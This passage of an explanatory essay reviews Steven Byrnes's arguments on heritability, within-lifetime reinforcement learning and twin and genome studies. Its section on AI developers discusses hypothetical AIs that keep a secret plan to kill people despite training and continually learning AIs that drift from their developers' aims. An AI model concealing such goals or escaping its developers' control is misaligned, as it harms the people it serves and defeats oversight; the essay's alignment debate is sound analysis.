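| Adults who have relearned only halfway | 0.75g + 0.25p + e | 50% | 6% |
| Adults who keep learning but all have the same inborn taste | e | 0% | 0% |

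Within-lifetime reinforcement learning is compatible with every row, so it doesn't imply high heritability by itself. Byrnes gets that implication by adding the premises that adults keep learning, that they try enough alternatives to find what suits them, and that parents have little leverage. The last premise matters only if some of what parents teach lasts.

The last row shows why reward functions also have to differ between people for genetic reasons. If everyone had the same taste for company, continuous learning would erase the parents' influence and leave only differences due to luck. Most of Byrnes's argument therefore depends on heritable differences in reward functions. He mentions these only in a parenthetical, where he calls them a major reason why adult personalities are heritable. Pope had made the same assumption in his reply to Miller. It is plausible, but Byrnes's post contains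 no direct evidence for it.

### What the commenters added

One commenter doubted that people try enough alternatives, because there are so many ways to live that finding the one that suits them best might take more than a lifetime, and parents influence where the search begins. The commenter thought that early experience might fix a person's sense of identity as well as their language, and warned against imagining that a child is trying to maximize reward. Byrnes had partly anticipated this warning in a footnote. In his view, whether a woman called Carol takes cocaine depends on whether the thought of taking it appeals to her when it comes into her head, which is different from whether cocaine would bring her reward later or whether she expects it to.

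Byrnes returned to the problem of exploration in 2025, when someone gave him the example of music. A child who learned an instrument continues to find playing rewarding, while an adult who never learned faces years of unrewarding practice and so doesn't start. Byrnes agreed that people can miss things they would love. Some people might be very happy in Churubusco, Indiana, but never go there. He thought such cases were exceptions, while the other person thought they were closer to the rule, but Byrnes suspected they were thinking of different kinds of things. He said personality tests mostly ask about things that everyone has tried, since even introverts go out sometimes. That seems right for sociability but less obviously right for religion, because plenty of people have never seriously tried a faith other than their parents'.

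Adults in the table's halfway row still carry half of their parents' original influence, but that influence accounts for only 6% of the variance because the calculation squares it. So a twin study that finds almost no effect of the shared environment doesn't show that adults relearned everything.

Another commenter suggested that genes could affect what people learn without affecting their reward circuits. For example, someone born small and weak is in more danger from aggressive people and wild activities, and may learn to be more anxious in general. Turner had said something similar about mathematical ability, in a reply that one of Miller's commenters quoted. He doubted that genes hard-code it, but thought they might affect how well the relevant brain regions learn. These suggestions make it easier to reconcile learning with heritability, but they also mean that we can't infer from a trait's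 heritability that people's reward functions differ.

The commenter who raised reflexes was right that genes sometimes directly control what we do. Byrnes can accept this, since on his account the brainstem works from birth. But a reflex such as blinking doesn't help explain why people's politics differ.

### Parents and AI developers

People who train an AI by reinforcement can write its reward function, which parents can't do for a child. In his October comment, Byrnes guessed that this was why shard theory had looked like a blank slate theory to Miller. Shard theorists sometimes discuss developers who can reward an AI whenever they like. If the developers could read the AI's thoughts perfectly and rewarded only good ones, Byrnes expected it would eventually want what they wanted. They could then perhaps let it control its own rewards and trust it to keep its aims. This sounds like parents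 brainwashing a young child who then stays brainwashed, but parents have no access to their children's reward circuits and can't read their minds.

In January he added that developers probably won't be able to read an AI's thoughts perfectly either. They would then share part of the parents' problem, because they may reward good behavior without knowing what motivated it.

Pope used the distinction between learning and behaviorism against a different opponent, Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023), which links to Byrnes's post. He compared the genome to an AI's training code and the connections between a person's neurons to the AI's trained weights. In a passage added after publication, he said that this is not a blank slate or behaviorist view, because genes can influence people's values through their reward circuits without setting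 the values directly. He concluded that we can learn little from evolution about how a trained AI will behave in new situations. Yudkowsky had used ice cream as an example of evolution's failure to control what people want. Pope replied that people like ice cream because they eat it and their inborn circuits reward them for it, and that the lesson for developers is not to reward AIs for bad actions. One reader objected that an AI will eventually have new experiences outside its carefully chosen training data. The reader argued that developers can't choose each reward from then on, because they, like evolution, have chosen only the mechanism that gives out rewards.

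By December 2023 Byrnes was using his post to argue against Pope. Pope and the AI researcher Nora Belrose had written an essay arguing that AI is easy to control, and put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. They pointed out that parents and society can influence a child's brain only from outside, through role models, rewards and punishments, yet most people turn out reasonably kind. They argued that developers should do better because they can inspect and modify every part of an AI. Byrnes's *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023) objects that this gives parents credit for something evolution did. He found it almost as absurd to say that we shape children into kind adults as to say that we shape them into adults with four-chambered hearts. Parents can ruin a child, for example through malnutrition or lead poisoning. But he thinks most people are kind because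 of inborn drives, which might take only hundreds of lines of code to describe, though nobody knows what those lines are.

This removes one reason for optimism, because if upbringing isn't what makes people kind, its apparent success can't reassure us about training AIs. But Byrnes said it wasn't an argument for doom.

Byrnes also disagreed with Pope and Belrose about whether training would remove an AI's secret plan to kill people. They expected that it would, since the AI could put the same circuitry to better use. Byrnes answered that a person can have a secret desire for years without acting on it, and the brain won't necessarily erase it. A commenter on *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* asked why anyone would expect the human reward system to erase all secret desires, and held that the optimistic argument works as long as developers adjust the AI's internals directly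 rather than rewarding and punishing it. This is a reasonable answer for AIs trained that way, but Byrnes was mainly worried about future AIs that learn more like brains do.

In 2025 someone suggested to Byrnes that people might have to raise such an AI as they raise children, and treat the reward function as just a starting point. Byrnes agreed that an AI's goals would depend on its experiences as well as its rewards. But he thought that no upbringing could make up for a bad reward function, and he used his two stories to explain why. A mouse learns that a certain smell comes before cheese. If cheese stops following the smell, the mouse generally unlearns the connection, whatever happened when it was young. In the same way, an AI that keeps learning would unlearn good habits from its early training if its reward function didn't keep supporting them in the outside world, which its developers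 can't control.

The other person replied that an AI can come to want almost anything that reliably precedes reward. If it were rewarded every time it solved a sudoku, it would start to look forward to solving sudokus. That is true, but on the continuous learning story the desire would fade once the rewards stopped. The argument also depends on the AI continuing to learn. If developers stop changing an AI's weights after training, it keeps whatever it had learned by then, as on the learn-then-get-stuck story. Byrnes expects the AIs he worries about to keep learning.

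## 2025 and 2026: how well the reply fits the evidence

Byrnes returned to the research on heritability in January 2025 with *Heritability: Five Battles*, which he was still revising in July 2026. He continues to hold that how parents raise their children has little effect on their personalities as adults. But he also discusses several things that adults do keep from childhood, including political party and religion. His 2023 post had mentioned only accents and phobias.

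### What people keep from childhood

For personality, Byrnes relies on adoption studies and on twins raised in different families. Thomas Bouchard and colleagues reported in 1990 that identical twins raised apart were almost exactly as similar in personality as identical twins raised together. If homes had a large, lasting effect on personality, the twins raised together should have been more alike.

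Politics and religion are different. Byrnes cites a 2012 paper by Hatemi and McDermott, who found that the shared environment strongly affects which party people identify with, but not how liberal or conservative they are. A 1990 study by Eaves and colleagues found that it strongly affects religious affiliation too.

He explains this partly by saying that Americans adopt a default party, Republican or Democrat, from the local culture of their childhood and often never change it. Each party has room for many kinds of people, so genes can still influence what sort of Republican someone becomes. Byrnes suspects that friends influence the choice of party more than parents do, though parents choose the neighborhood.

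His other explanation is the exploration problem, and Churubusco is again the example. An average American has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of living there as an adult. The chance is much higher for someone who grew up there, even if they later moved away, because they know what the town is like and how to get by in it. Their parents made living there an option without making them want to. Every adult, by contrast, has tried dishonesty and vanity. Parents should therefore have more lasting influence on obscure hobbies and careers than on honesty, and Bouchard's study did find strong effects of the shared environment on a couple of tests of vocational interests.

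Byrnes uses the same idea to explain a puzzle about birth order. In a survey of an online community he belongs to, 72% of respondents with exactly one sibling were the older of the two, although birth order seems to have little or no effect on personality. He thinks younger siblings copy the more ordinary interests of older ones, and so may never discover a niche community they would have loved.

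For party and religion, this account looks like an after-the-fact fix, because Byrnes added it to explain findings that others had already published. The fix isn't arbitrary, though, since a commenter had raised the exploration problem in 2023. To test the account as a prediction, someone would have to say in advance which options people rarely explore, then check whether upbringing has lasting effects on those.

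The Churubusco explanation also works less well for party and religion than for small towns, since most Democrats already know about the Republican Party. Continuous learning could still explain why they don't switch if both parties suit most people about equally well and nothing pushes them to relearn. But we would need evidence for this beyond the fact that they don't switch. These exceptions matter for the dispute because Miller was writing about values, and party and religion are much closer to what he meant than sociability is.

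A reader of the essay suggested another way childhood could matter. If some people's genes made them pay more attention to snakes, they would be more likely to be frightened by one and develop a phobia. The phobia would be heritable and parenting would make little difference to it, yet a therapist might trace each case to a particular childhood scare. The reader remembered older children inventing a story about a kidnapper in the neighborhood. The reader was frightened enough to ask to move house, and found traces of that fear as an adult. Without that story, something else would probably have had the same effect.

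Byrnes replied that he would have said something similar. But the example weakens his inference from heritability to continuous learning. These people learned something in childhood that then stayed fixed, and a twin study would still find high heritability and little influence from the home.

### Does heritability rise with age?

The continuous learning story suggests that the heritability of values should rise with age, as it does for intelligence. *From observational to dynamic genetics* (2014) reports that the heritability of intelligence rises from 41% in early childhood to 66% in young adulthood, and that the heritability of body mass index and anxiety also rises. Its proposed explanation resembles Byrnes's: as people grow up, they increasingly choose surroundings that match their genetic dispositions, such as friends who also want to do well at school.

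Personality doesn't show the same steady rise. A meta-analysis that Miller cited, covering 24 studies and about 21,000 pairs of siblings, found that heritability decreased slightly with age. *The importance of genotype-by-age interactions for the development of repeatable behavior* (2015) describes heritability as fairly constant in early life, rising in adolescence and young adulthood, and falling in late adulthood.

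Callous-unemotional traits, such as a lack of guilt and empathy, are also highly heritable from early on. In *Genetic and environmental influences on the developmental trajectory of callous‐unemotional traits*, genes accounted for 67% of the variation at age 7, 51% at age 9 and more than half at 16. But the genetic influences already present at 7 explained only 14% of the variation at 16, while influences that first appeared at 16 explained 36%. Some of the new influences might reflect changes in the reward function at puberty, as Byrnes would expect. Others might appear because teenagers get into situations that young children don't.

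Flat or falling heritability doesn't refute the continuous learning story. In the invented example about sociability, heritability rose because the parents' influence faded. If the home has little influence on a trait to begin with, heritability can't rise much in this way. Heritability can also fall because other differences between people grow. If we raise the variance due to luck among the adults in that example from 0.5 to 1.5, heritability drops from 67% to 1/2.5, or 40%, although their inborn taste for company affects them as much as before. According to the 2015 article, heritability declines in late adulthood because the effects of people's different experiences accumulate while the genetic variance stays about the same.

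That accumulation is awkward for Byrnes, because relearning should erase the effects of past bad luck as well as those of parents. He could answer that older people's present circumstances differ more, so that a widow and a new grandmother learn different things because they now find different things rewarding. This is plausible, but then his account no longer predicts whether heritability will rise or fall.

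Political attitudes would make a better test, because upbringing visibly affects some of them. If Byrnes is right about defaults, fraternal twins who leave home should become less alike in how liberal or conservative they are, and identical twins should diverge less. Both kinds of twins should mostly keep their party affiliation from childhood.

### The missing heritability

Twin studies typically put heritability at 50–60%, averaged over many traits, while studies that add up the effects of common DNA variants get 20–30%. Geneticists call the gap "missing heritability", and it can be much larger for behavior. *Missing Heritability*, an essay by Scott Alexander, quotes estimates of 69% from twins and 5% from measured DNA for teacher-reported attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

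Byrnes considers three explanations. Twin studies might be badly wrong, DNA studies might be too small or miss rare variants, or the effects of genes might not simply add together. He favors the second explanation for height and probably IQ, and the third for adult personality and mental health.

He bases this on a two-step model. In the first step, the effects of many gene variants add up to an inborn trait, such as how easily someone gets overstimulated. In the second, these traits lead to outcomes, and the relationship needn't be linear. One person may avoid parties because they are overwhelming, and another because they are boring. A variant that makes people slightly more excitable would then make some of them more sociable and others less so, and a study of its average effect on sociability might find nothing.

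Traits can also multiply one another's effects. For example, thrill-seeking may be especially likely to cause serious sports injuries in people with weak bones. If 1,000 variants affect thrill-seeking and another 1,000 affect bone strength, a million pairs of variants interact in their effect on injury risk, each far too weakly to detect. The genes in a pair might never be active in the same cell.

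This model fits well with learning from reward, since the inborn traits could include differences in the reward function and the second step could be a lifetime of learning. But it would fit just as well if the traits were the specialized evolved adaptations Miller has in mind.

#### How C turns negative

Identical twins share every combination of genes. Fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary, but only about a quarter of the pairs of those genes, and even fewer of the larger combinations. If combinations matter a lot, identical twins should be more than twice as similar as fraternal twins.

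Byrnes quotes results on neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious and upset, from a large study of twins and their families by Finkel and McGue. The correlations were 0.42–0.49 for identical twins and 0.07–0.14 for siblings. If we take 0.45 and 0.10 as typical values, and treat siblings as equivalent to fraternal twins, the standard formulas give:

- A = 2(0.45 − 0.10) = 0.70
- C = 2 × 0.10 − 0.45 = −0.25
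- E = 1 − 0.45 = 0.55

The shared environment can't explain a negative share of the variation, and genes can't explain 70% of it when people with the same genes correlate at only 0.45. So at least one of the assumptions behind the formulas must be wrong. Researchers often set C to zero, which hides the problem. *The Genetic and Environmental Architecture of the Human Functional Connectome* (2026) reports the same pattern. Its correlations for internalizing problems, such as anxiety, were 0.41 for identical twins and 0.11 for fraternal twins. For externalizing problems, such as aggression, they were 0.40 and 0.06.

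In 2026, with help from a reader, Byrnes worked out how much of the variation additive effects could explain in such cases. If A is the additive share of the variance, N is the share due to combinations of genes, and the shared environment has no effect, then rMZ = A + N. The fraternal twin correlation, rDZ, is half of A plus between zero and a quarter of N, so A is at most 2rDZ and at least 4rDZ − rMZ. For neuroticism, the upper limit is 0.20. The lower limit is just below zero, so it rules nothing out.

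#### What whole genomes show

Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes*, provide a way to check this. They analyzed the whole genomes of 347,630 people of European ancestry in the UK Biobank, a large British health database, and estimated the additive effects of about 40 million variants. They then compared the results with estimates from relatives in the same database. Averaged over 34 traits, the genomes accounted for about 88% of the heritability estimated from relatives. These were the results for some traits related to behavior:

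| Trait | Heritability from whole genomes | Heritability from relatives |
|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.347 | 0.409 |
| Fluid intelligence | 0.328 | 0.405 |
| Neuroticism | 0.185 | 0.212 |
| Ever smoked | 0.174 | 0.248 |
| Sleep duration | 0.125 | 0.106 |
| Number of children | 0.075 | 0.152 |

The genome estimate for neuroticism, 0.185, is just below Byrnes's upper limit. It is also far above the figure he quoted in 2025 from the behavior geneticist Eric Turkheimer, who said that DNA-based estimates for personality were often closer to 0.01. So some of the missing heritability that Byrnes attributed to combinations of genes was probably due to the limits of earlier DNA studies.

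That still leaves a gap between 0.185 and the correlation of about 0.45 for identical twins. Combinations of genes could explain it, as Byrnes thinks. But identical twins might also be more alike because people treat them more alike, or the Biobank's questionnaire might be less reliable than the ones twin researchers use.

The geneticist Sasha Gusev mostly blames the twin studies. In *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered*, he compares two methods that use genetic differences within families. One picks up the effects of gene combinations and the other mostly doesn't, but both give an average heritability of about 30%. He concludes that combinations matter little on average and that twin studies overestimate heritability about twofold. However, most of the traits in these comparisons are physical, and Byrnes also expects genetic effects to add up for those. On personality,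 the evidence from separated twins favors Byrnes, since their parents can't have made them similar by treating them as a pair.

Gusev's doubts are more persuasive for education. Correcting for ancestry and geography lowered the genome estimates for education and fluid intelligence from 48–61% to 32–34%. Even the corrected figures may still include effects of families and places that are correlated with certain genes. Comparisons between siblings avoid this problem. The largest, with about 80,000 pairs, put the heritability of education at 7.6%, with a standard error of 9.5 percentage points. A study in Mexico City put it at −10%, with a standard error of 11 points. The true figure may be well below 35%, but these estimates are too uncertain to support a much more specific conclusion.

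Part of the trouble is that different methods may estimate different quantities, as *Heritability: A Counterfactual Perspective* (2026) points out. Alexander observed in *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won* that partisans on both sides thought the whole-genome study had settled the debate but disagreed about what it showed.

#### What this means for upbringing

If Byrnes is right about combinations of genes, twin studies can hide real effects of upbringing. Suppose additive effects explain 10% of the variation in a trait, combinations of two genes explain 30%, and the shared environment explains 10%. Identical twins would correlate at 0.50, and fraternal twins at 0.05 + 0.075 + 0.10 = 0.225. The formula would then give C = 0.45 − 0.50 = −0.05, and a researcher might report that the home had no effect. Byrnes recognizes this problem, so he puts more weight on adoption studies.

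His explanation for personality doesn't apply to values in general. In the 2015 meta-analysis, fraternal twins were almost as similar in their social values as identical twins, the opposite of the pattern for neuroticism.

Turkheimer, whose book prompted Byrnes's essay, accepts that identical twins are very similar. But he argues that complex differences between people generally don't have identifiable genetic or environmental causes, because the effects of any one gene or event get lost in the complicated process of development. Looking for such causes, he says, is like trying to explain plate tectonics by the chemistry of individual rocks. He wouldn't be surprised if genes explained 5% of the differences between his three children.

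Byrnes replies that the children would have been much more alike if they had been identical triplets, so a figure near 50% would be more appropriate. He also doubts that such a tangled process would give separated twins such similar personalities. He seems right about this, but we can't infer from the twins' similarity whether anyone will be able to trace the steps from a gene to a personality, which is Turkheimer's main concern.

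### Which rewards?

None of these studies measured what people find rewarding, so they can't provide the evidence for heritable differences in reward functions that *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* lacked. The 2025 essay doesn't provide it either, or show that such differences influence what people come to value. The findings on callous-unemotional traits are suggestive, because a child who feels little when others suffer may well have different social rewards. But children have already had years to learn by the time they are scored for callousness.

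Byrnes hopes that genetics can eventually help identify inborn traits. If the same variants raise the risk of several psychiatric conditions in the same proportions, they probably act through a common trait. Researchers might be able to work backwards from many such patterns to a list of these traits, which Byrnes says he is extremely interested in seeing.

Byrnes has also tried to work out what the social rewards might be. In the 2025 essay he describes a tendency to "like / admire" certain people. If a girl admires an older friend who likes a band, she will start to like the band too, and may come to feel that it is objectively good. Toddlers admire their parents to some extent, but they admire somewhat older children at least as much, and by puberty their admiration for their parents may have turned negative. Byrnes thinks this is how most children absorb the norms of their culture, and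 why those norms can change so fast. Most American women stopped breastfeeding within one generation in the mid-twentieth century, although their ancestors had done it since the age of the dinosaurs.

In a later series of essays on social drives, he proposes an inborn "Approval Reward" and connects it with both enforcing norms and seeking status. Drives like these could explain why people adopt the values of those around them. They don't yet answer the question he left open in 2022 of why Alice, the woman in his example, would find authoritarian ideas appealing when someone else with the same friends would not. A strong desire for approval should make her adopt the politics of the people around her, whether authoritarian or liberal.

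Byrnes now argues more like Miller. He cites the biologist Robert Trivers, who pointed out in the 1970s that parents and children have partly different evolutionary interests. Children who let their parents mold them completely would have been at an evolutionary disadvantage, so Byrnes finds it implausible that evolution made them so easy to indoctrinate. He also thinks children admire older children because copying them was useful to our ancestors. Miller had complained that shard theory made no use of this kind of reasoning about the evolutionary function of behavior, but that complaint doesn't apply to Byrnes.

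Byrnes linked to the new essay under Miller's in January 2025. Miller doesn't appear to have answered it, or the 2023 post.

The disagreement about how much evolution built in remains. Pope and Turner propose "crude" rewards, Miller proposes many specialized adaptations, and Byrnes falls in between with thousands of lines of code. On Pope and Turner's view, jealousy, for example, would have to grow out of fairly simple rewards through experience. Miller expects inborn machinery for jealousy itself. Byrnes's view allows for intricate social rewards that evolved for a purpose, but people would still have to learn whom to be jealous of and what counts as a betrayal. Jealousy could be equally heritable in all three cases, so to find out who is right, researchers would have to identify the circuits and what activates them.
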